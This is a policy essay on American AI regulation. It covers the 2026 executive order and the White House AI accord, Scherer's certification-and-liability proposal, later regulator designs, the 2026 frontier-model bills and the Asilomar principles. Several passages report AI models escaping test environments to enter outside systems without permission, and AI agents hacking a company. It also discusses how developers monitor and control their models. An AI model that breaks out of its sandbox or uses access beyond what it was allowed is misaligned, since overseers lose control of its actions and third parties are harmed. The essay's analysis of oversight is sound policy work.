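President Biden first relied on voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July and September 2023. His executive order of October 2023 then gave dozens of tasks to existing agencies. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. But the order also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to tell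 the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests.

This duty turned the 2016 request for information into a requirement. It covered the training of general-purpose models before they became products, a stage that the product-by-product method could not reach. A company could go ahead once it had reported, so the duty was not a licence. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His Action Plan of that July promised a "try-first" culture and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*.

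### Voluntary oversight in 2026

The administration changed course in part when new models proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up classified tests of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

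The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Licensing had become a central dispute ten years after the subcommittee argued that policy need not depend on views about superintelligence. Members of Congress were proposing a new regulator, while the White House still preferred to cooperate with companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that officials met the main developers in August to clarify the arrangements but kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller companies.

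On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

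The six companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will assess it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

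Several signatories had recently had such problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These incidents showed a problem of control that did not depend on the models being conscious, although the Chamber of Commerce had linked the two in 2016.

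Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the text only raises the possibility of turning the promises into law "over time". The auditors report to a company's board, whereas the 2023 order had required companies to report to the government. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force, formed to coordinate its law enforcement in AI cases. Both groups largely continue the 2016 practice of working through existing agencies.

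The six companies agreed to deadlines for the Accord when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the same timetable on 6 December.

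The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards the auditors will check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but they do so under federal law and public supervision.

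## A certification agency backed by liability: Scherer's proposal of 2016

While the White House was preparing to rely on existing regulators, several American lawyers wanted a new one. Matthew Scherer, an attorney in private practice, published the most detailed plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. A company could sell an uncertified system, but it would face much heavier liability for any harm the system caused.

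### Why Scherer thought AI hard to regulate

Under American law, a company often escapes liability for harm that it could not have foreseen. AI systems are useful partly because they find answers that people would not. C-Path, a program that examined breast cancer tissue, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted the prevailing medical view. A program that drives a car can also act in ways its makers did not expect, and cause harm. If it keeps learning after it is sold, its behaviour will depend on experiences that its makers could not predict. Scherer feared that courts would treat those experiences as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that releases the maker from liability, and so leave victims with nobody to sue.

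People may also lose control of a system. Scherer distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which nobody can. He took an example from a leading AI textbook, in which a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering kills everyone, because people will always suffer in some way while they are alive. But his argument did not depend on such scenarios. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back within an hour. An exchange can cancel bad trades afterwards, but in other industries the damage may be permanent, so Scherer wanted some checks before systems were released.

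The way people develop AI makes such checks difficult. A government can see a nuclear power station or a chemical plant and knows who owns it, but anyone with a laptop can contribute to AI software alongside strangers in other countries. By April 2015, users had made more than 18,000 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code. Nine people changed it on a single day that month, and some of them did not say where they lived. A company may combine this code with secret components from other firms, and neither its customers nor its distributors can easily find a fault in the result.

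Scherer nonetheless thought regulation feasible, because large companies were taking over the field. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build the strongest systems for many years. He was largely right, and regulators today can easily identify the leading developers. Regulation becomes difficult again when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy and alter the model.

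### Congress, agency and courts

Scherer assigned each part of the work to the institution best suited to it. Congress would set the goals, since elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, or whether a machine should ever make certain police and military decisions. But politicians have little time for technical detail. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee advised new House members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls.

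Scherer proposed that an agency judge which systems were safe and that courts decide who should pay for a harm. An agency can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. Courts can compel a company to hand over its records, so they are good at establishing what happened in a particular case. They are worse at judging a technology as a whole, because each side picks its own expert witnesses and a jury hears far more about the harm than about the benefits. For example, an investment program may lose a large sum on one trade and still make its owner money overall, but the trial will concern that one trade.

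### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's Act would begin by stating its purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. A board appointed by the president with the approval of Congress would write the agency's rules, and a separate staff of specialists would examine individual systems.

A developer who wanted a certificate would first test the system in a closed environment. The board might forbid tests on networked computers, robots, machines connected to a 3D printer, or systems above a certain level of computing power. Developers who followed these rules would be exempt from strict liability during testing. The board could tighten the rules immediately and invite comments afterwards. A ban on networked tests would have prevented Anthropic's incidents of 2026.

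The developer would then give the agency its test results, a description of the hardware and software used in the tests, the complete source code and anything else relevant to safety. The source code of a modern language model would reveal little, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data. An agency would have to demand these as other material relevant to safety. The agency's staff would run their own tests and judge the system against published standards covering physical danger, the system's goals and the means of human control. They could certify a system for only some uses. New versions of certified systems, and certified systems intended for new settings, would go through a faster procedure.

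Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had failed to take reasonable care in designing, making or operating it. If the system was uncertified, its developer, distributor, seller and operator would all be strictly liable, without proof of negligence. Liability would be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full damages from any one of them. Whichever company paid could then sue the others for their shares.

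If a victim won a negligence case over a certified system but every responsible company was insolvent, the agency would pay the shortfall from a fund financed by fees or Congress. It would also publish a report whenever a court found negligence in a certified design, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after an air crash.

Protection would end where someone modified the system. A developer would have to forbid distributors and retailers to alter its product, or lose its protection. If the parties disagreed about whether a product still matched its certificate, a judge would decide before trial at what point it had changed. Companies involved before that point would face a negligence claim, and those involved after it would face strict liability. Programs that had already been on the market for a year when the Act passed would normally be exempt, but the agency could set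 up a separate review for dangerous ones.

### How strong is the incentive?

Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, whether or not it is certified, and a victim has a 30 per cent chance of proving negligence. Without a certificate, the company's expected cost is $1 million. With one, the company pays only if the victim proves negligence, so the expected cost falls to $300,000.

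A company with assets of only $20 million cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders, and so it has less to gain from a certificate:

| Illustration | Expected liability, uncertified | Expected liability, certified | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company able to pay $100 million | $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Company with $20 million | $0.2 million | $0.06 million | $0.14 million |

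If certification costs $0.5 million, the richer company will apply and the poorer one will not, although their systems are equally dangerous. If the possible harm rises to $100 billion, the poorer company still saves only $0.14 million. Once the harm exceeds everything a company owns, the company has no more incentive to prevent a larger harm than a smaller one. The largest companies can pay far more, but they too would go bankrupt long before paying for a global catastrophe.

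Joint liability helps in the middle of this range. If a distributor with $200 million sells the poorer company's system, the victim can recover the full $100 million from the distributor. The distributor will insist on a certificate or refuse to sell the product, and certifying again saves the companies $0.7 million between them. Joint liability fails if nobody in the chain has enough money to pay the damages, if the developer gives the software away without a distributor, or if the harm is so great that no court remains to hear the case.

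Certification can also leave victims worse off. In the illustration, those harmed by a certified system receive nothing in seven cases out of ten, because the fund pays only people who have proved negligence. If the company could have paid in full, victims' expected uncompensated loss would rise from nothing to $0.35 million, even if certification halved the chance of harm. The fund also excludes uncertified systems, so someone who suffered $100 million of harm from the poorer company's uncertified product would recover $20 million at most. The Act's benefit therefore depends heavily on how much safer certification makes a system. Scherer acknowledged that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, the government might have to require approval before sale, as it does for drugs.

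### Other designs for a regulator

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had suggested a weaker body in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). When some Toyota cars appeared to accelerate on their own, the road safety agency had to ask NASA engineers to help look for an electronic fault. Calo's commission would have provided such expertise to other agencies, courts and Congress, but would not have written rules, at least at first. The European Parliament asked for a somewhat similar robotics agency in 2017. Governments can easily ignore an advisory body, but one whose founders misjudged the technology does little damage.

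Andrew Tutt, a Washington lawyer, proposed much stricter regulation than Scherer in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its power over new drugs after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Tutt wanted a similar agency to sort algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, on a scale from fully predictable programs to ones capable of improving themselves. The agency would keep the more dangerous kinds off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Unlike Scherer's agency, it could therefore stop a company willing to risk bankruptcy.

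In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that governments should be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive". He had already suggested "some regulatory oversight" in a 2014 interview that Scherer quoted. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the regulator should first learn about the technology and write rules only once it understood the dangers. This reasonably answers Ducey's objection, but Musk did not say what powers the regulator should eventually have.

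Hadfield and Clark proposed in December 2019 that governments should leave much of the work of regulating AI to competing private regulators. They published a revised version as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. They argue that legislators cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and that industry bodies that write technical standards end up making moral and political choices that voters should control.

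In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents by self-driving vehicles. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes. Banks, carmakers and other companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which might monitor them with its own AI systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in better methods of oversight, and they hope that one regulator could obtain licences in many countries.

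Competition could also favour lenient regulators. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit the private regulators and set rules to protect their integrity. These safeguards should work where failures are frequent enough to count, as with fraudulent payments. They are much weaker against rare disasters, because a careless regulator may have a perfect record until the first disaster happens.

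A California bill of 2025, SB 813, combined these ideas with Scherer's. Private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI systems, and developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits in return. It did not pass that year.

### Certifying a product that keeps changing

In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the Irish legal scholar John Danaher pointed to a tension in Scherer's plan. If AI systems act in ways that their designers cannot anticipate, a government examiner can hardly certify them as safe. Danaher thought the plan was probably better than nothing, but of little use against a threat to human existence. He also doubted that it would reach scattered groups of developers who did not intend to sell a product.

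Regulators certify some things whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, including new drugs, by testing them on enough cases and limiting their use. Unlike a drug, a program that learns may change after approval. In April 2019 the FDA published a proposal to address this problem in medical software. Until then, it had mostly approved "locked" programs, which always give the same answer to the same input. A significant change to an approved program could require a new application, so a company might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the delay.

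The FDA proposed to approve a plan for future changes together with the product. The company would state which parts of the program it expected to change, how it would collect new data and retrain and test the program, and what results the new version had to achieve. It could then release any version that stayed within the plan without seeking approval again. One of the agency's examples was an app that helps dermatologists assess photographs of skin lesions. The maker could improve the app's accuracy under the plan, but would need a new review before offering it directly to patients.

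In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides people in taking ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan of this kind for later changes. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance two years later. The FDA also tested another part of the proposal, which was to assess software companies as a whole so that those with good quality controls could face lighter checks on each product. It ended that trial in 2022, after concluding that the existing law did not suit the idea.

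The FDA's experience partly answers Danaher's objection by showing that an agency can certify a changing product if it also approves the limits of the change. This suggests a better rule than Scherer's, which removed a modified system's protection until the agency had reviewed the new version. But the method depends on the product having a narrow purpose. A dermatologist can check whether a new version of the skin app recognises more melanomas. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list in advance all the tasks it will perform, and one round of training may change its behaviour in thousands of them.

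### Definition, expertise, capture and delay

Scherer defined AI, in a deliberately circular way, as machines that do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. This includes harmless chess programs. He left the legal definition to the agency, which would revise it regularly. Because the definition would determine the agency's power, he wanted Congress to approve every revision. In practice, Congress would probably have to pass a new law each time.

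The AI Now Institute, in an analysis of FDA-style rules for AI, found the same problem in deciding which companies belong to the AI market. If every company that builds AI for its own use counts, Walmart is an AI company. The institute was also sceptical of thresholds based on computing power. The threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was set just above the level of the largest model then in use, so it exempted every existing system, and even a small system can do serious damage in a hospital or a court. A threshold is nevertheless easy to apply and suits dangers that come from a model's general abilities, while existing agencies can deal with the dangers of AI in hospitals.

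Scherer worried that the agency might lack expertise. When a technology is new, the people building it may be the only ones who understand its risks, and private companies will pay them more than a government can. The methods also change, so an expert on one generation of AI may misjudge the next. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared a year after his article. These are reasons to pay examiners well and replace them often, but not to rely instead on courts or Congress, which know even less. An agency that tests every system submitted to it would also learn things that no single developer knows.

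Industry might come to dominate its regulator, a problem known as capture. According to one estimate cited by the AI Now Institute, fees from drug companies and other applicants pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. Scherer allowed for fees as one way to finance his compensation fund. Congress could avoid dependence on fees by funding the agency from taxes, though its members are also open to lobbying. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme would depend on industry even more, because the companies they oversee would be their customers.

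An agency may also act too slowly. Before it can issue a rule, an American agency usually has to analyse the costs, obtain White House review and consider public comments, and by then the product it regulates may be obsolete. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute advises Congress to give a new agency explicit power to interpret its own statute, but warns that courts might still find that Congress delegated too much authority.

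Delay would do less damage under Scherer's Act than under Tutt's proposal, because a company that did not want to wait could sell its product uncertified and accept strict liability. But the AI Now Institute considers control over market entry essential to the FDA's effectiveness, and notes that large technology companies can treat ordinary penalties as a routine expense. Both points are sound, and the better design depends largely on the size of the harm. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without holding up useful products if the company can pay for the damage, but if the damage would be more than it can pay, the government needs the power to keep the product off the market.

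### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress has passed nothing like Scherer's Act, but in 2026 several members proposed a new regulator for the most capable models. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September the head of Anthropic called for slower development, and that Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. President Trump dismissed their appeal and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

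Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Obernolte's office says the duties increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, risk management plans and reports of serious incidents. As in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would license private organisations to assess the companies. The secretary of commerce could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

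The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists a model's evasion of its developer's control as a risk, but excludes dangers from information that people can easily find elsewhere. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, and that most categories of incident would have to be reported even if nobody had been harmed. It adds that, to guard against capture, Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the private assessors remain independent of the industry.

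Trahan published a revised outline in November that lets stronger state laws stand. The original would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

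Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to Tutt's proposal. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the checks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a dangerous one. The bill would also set civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

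| Proposal | Who examines the system | Can a company release it without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Calo, 2014 | Nobody; the commission advises other agencies | Yes |
| Scherer, 2016 | The developer, then the agency's staff | Yes, with strict liability |
| Tutt, 2017 | The agency, using evidence from trials | Not if it is one of the more dangerous kinds |
| Hadfield and Clark, 2019 and 2026 | A licensed private regulator | Depends on the regulator's rules |
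| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Independent organisations | Yes, unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Independent organisations | No |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | Only if it meets federal standards |

None of the three bills adopts Scherer's proposal of lighter liability in exchange for a certificate. The SAFE AI Act does address his worry about unforeseeable behaviour, by making developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways the developers did not intend. The bill also includes a power to block release, which is necessary for harms too large for any company to pay for.

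The bill would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would be enough to ban fully automated AI research. Such a power would apply at a much earlier stage of development than the previous proposals, which concentrated on whether a finished product was safe to sell. The secretary of commerce would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

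## The Asilomar principles of 2017: norms written by researchers

Scherer wanted Congress to set the goals for AI. In January 2017 AI researchers and other specialists tried to agree on the goals themselves. The Future of Life Institute invited them to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where they settled on 23 principles for developing AI. The principles were not binding, so their influence would depend on the standing of the people who signed them.

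Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and the American government put their advice into practice within about a year.

### The meeting of 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists feared that such hybrids might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In 1974 Berg and colleagues publicly asked biologists to suspend some of this research until they understood the hazards. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

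In February 1975, about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists spent four days at Asilomar working out how to resume the experiments. They matched precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, so biologists who ignored them could lose their laboratory's funding. As evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, and most of this work is now routine.

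The NIH rules did not bind privately funded companies, but this mattered little in 1976, when the biotechnology industry barely existed. By 2017, companies such as Google and Facebook ran and funded many of the leading AI laboratories, so no public funder had the power over AI that the NIH had over biology. AI researchers also had less in common than the biologists had. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the 2017 conference, called it a standard-setting exercise in a field with "no cohesive identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

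Participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, had already concluded that the model no longer suited even biology, because commercial interests had grown and opinion had become polarised. Berg wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-government.

### How the organisers arrived at 23 principles

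The institute's staff collected views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and dangers, looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they then surveyed the people they had invited and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups debated the wording, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then polled attendees on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

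Under this rule, 16 objectors in a room of 150 could block a principle. The rule prevented a narrow majority from speaking for the whole field, but it also favoured wording that people could accept for opposite reasons. If half of the guests wanted limits on superintelligence and the other half thought the subject a distraction, a proposal to limit the training of AI systems would win about 50 per cent. A statement that superintelligence should benefit everyone might win nearly 100 per cent, because neither side would have to give anything up. If more than a tenth of the guests worked for AI companies, they could also block any principle that their employers disliked.

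The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he recalls that some guests rolled their eyes at the exercise, while people at other tables nearly came to blows. People can easily agree that AI should benefit everybody and still disagree about what that requires anyone to do.

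### What the principles would require

The final text of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first five principles, on research, cover its goals, funding, relations with policy-makers, openness, and competition between laboratories. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover safety, explanations for harm and court decisions, responsibility, privacy, human control, the sharing of benefits, and autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues, including catastrophic risks and superintelligence. Almost all of the 23 principles use "should". The only three that use "must" concern protecting liberty when AI processes personal data, planning for risks, and AI systems that improve themselves.

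Under the principle on race avoidance, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". In 2017 AI laboratories had no common safety standards, and the principle created no body to write them. It also did little to reduce the incentive to race. Laboratories may all prefer that everyone take care, but one that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A promise to cooperate helps only if each laboratory can see that the others are keeping it. According to Alexander, the guests at Asilomar discussed this problem, but they were mostly American and European and realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

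The Future of Life Institute's *State of California endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, among the signatories. Both were still competing to build stronger systems in September 2026, when they supported a call for the whole industry to slow down.

Under the human control principle, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" to pursue objectives that people have chosen. An army whose officers decide to let a drone pick its own targets would satisfy this wording. So would a bank whose managers approve a lending program once and never review it again. The principle does not require people to monitor the system after delegating or to remain able to overrule it, an omission that matters more as systems become more capable.

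The principle on recursive self-improvement is firmer, requiring "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. But it does not specify the measures, and it covers only systems "designed" for this purpose. METR estimated that AI was already responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research by November 2026. A company could argue that the principle did not apply when its engineers used its models to build better ones, because it had designed those models for general work. The draft SAFE AI Act avoids this problem because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, whatever the designers intended.

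The principle of shared prosperity is that AI's economic gains "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Higher wages, cheaper goods, taxes or a payment to every person on earth could all fit this principle, although each would cost different people different amounts. The signatories supported it for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher in Montreal, thought a more equal society would reduce the danger of people misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expected all jobs to disappear and thought sharing was people's only chance of being provided for.

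### Where the wording hid disagreement

Opinions differed even more on the principle of capability caution. Because experts had reached no consensus, people were to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy compared AI safety to cryptography, in which designers prepare for the worst case. He concluded that people should assume AI "will become maximally capable", and that "we will still be in great shape" if this proves wrong.

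Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the same principle but worried that readers would draw this kind of conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he agreed that a scientist should not make strong assumptions without evidence. But he thought the principle implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists misusing AI.

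The wording supports Weld's cautious reading better, because avoiding the assumption that AI has a limit does not mean assuming that it has none. Yampolskiy's comparison also works only when the precaution has little downside. A longer cryptographic key is a small burden even if nobody attacks it, whereas halting useful research on a mistaken assumption could mean losing large benefits. But the institute's own commentary was closer to Yampolskiy. Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) interprets the principle to mean that, until better evidence arrives, it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. Guruduth Banavar of IBM also supported the principle, but whereas Yampolskiy feared losing control of AI, Banavar did not want "artificial limits" on how advanced it could become.

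Another principle calls for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Weld found this impossible to oppose but did not think people should spend much time on existential risk. Yampolskiy thought nothing could matter more than preventing extinction, even if its probability was small. Both could accept the principle, but a government applying it would have to decide whose estimate of the risk to use.

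### The invited elite and the case for starting with norms

Blue and Hogan argue that the process let people with a stake in AI define its problems. The institute published the principles and many of the talks, but outsiders had no chance to shape the agenda. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, were absent. Blue and Hogan think superintelligence received attention because of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They argue that this distracted from the harm that existing systems did to disadvantaged groups and encouraged governments to leave regulation to the companies.

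The critics are right about the guest list, which was especially important because each principle needed 90 per cent support, so a different tenth of the attendees could have removed different principles. Their complaint about the agenda is less convincing, since only five of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group and several others deal with privacy, responsibility and decisions in court. The charge of favouring self-regulation fits the principles better than it fits the institute that organised the conference. A company could sign the principles and change nothing, but the institute later campaigned for binding laws, and in October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in calling for AI licensing.

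Supporters regarded the principles as a beginning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called them "a work in progress". Weld had doubts about the wording and priorities but thought it important to go ahead, even imperfectly. The argument for agreeing on norms before passing laws is that a legislature can hardly require developers to align AI with human values until researchers accept that alignment is a problem and have some idea how to solve it. Lawmakers could then build on the shared norms.

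Alexander's account gives this argument some support. A speaker at Asilomar told of a young researcher who studied AI safety in secret because he feared his professor's disapproval, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. After prominent researchers had applauded the subject in public, others could work on it more openly. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders spoke at the conference, reported that more than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of that month. The number eventually reached 5,720.

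The 1975 meeting also produced norms before there was any regulation, but a funder was ready to enforce them. No comparable body took up the 2017 principles. In its pause letter of March 2023, the institute quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources" and complained that this was not happening.

### Testing whether a code changes decisions

Even without a regulator, principles might still have influenced developers. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a similar possibility in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, was then updating its code for the first time since 1992.

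The three researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short stories, each posing an ethical choice at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction. The code had no observed effect on the answers.

This is evidence that merely reading a document does not have a large effect on people's choices, but the experiment could have missed a small one. If the two groups were of equal size, each had about 84 people, enough to detect a difference of around 20 percentage points on a single question but not a difference of five. The choices were also hypothetical, and the experiment could not measure what happens when colleagues discuss a code for years or an employer punishes people for breaking it. A doctor who seriously breaches a professional code may lose the licence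 to practise, but neither the code in the experiment nor the Asilomar principles carried any such penalty.

### California's endorsement

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution by the Republican assemblyman Kevin Kiley, expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. More than 60 Assembly members co-authored it, and the Senate approved it unanimously. A resolution of this kind creates no duties, so legislators could support it without deciding what any company had to do.

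In 2023 the California State Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a new resolution that its staff described as "virtually identical" to the first. It went to a Senate committee that August, and the records of the California Legislature (2023) list no later action. In September 2025 the state enacted its first law aimed specifically at the most capable models. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, duties much more specific than anything agreed at Asilomar. California had moved from norms to law, as supporters of the principles hoped, but this took seven years, during which ChatGPT changed the politics of AI.

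### The weapons principle and the talks in Geneva

One principle addressed a subject that governments were already discussing: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Weld hoped to avoid such a race but complained that the principle had no "operational form". He explained that a race needs at least two participants, and each can claim that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that the other is racing.

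A treaty could remove this difficulty by forbidding every state to make or use particular weapons, whatever its rivals do. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. But inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because a software change may be enough to let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets.

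States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, a month before the Asilomar conference, the parties set up a formal group of experts. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At their review conference in December 2021, most wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference instead gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider possible measures.

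The parties later asked the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. By that August, more than 70 states were ready to begin negotiations based on its text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. The group finished on 5 September with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes as "significantly watered down".

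In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and that nine states, including China, abstained. Support was 92 per cent, enough to meet the threshold used at Asilomar. But the opponents included leading developers of these weapons, and the convention's rules gave every party a veto.

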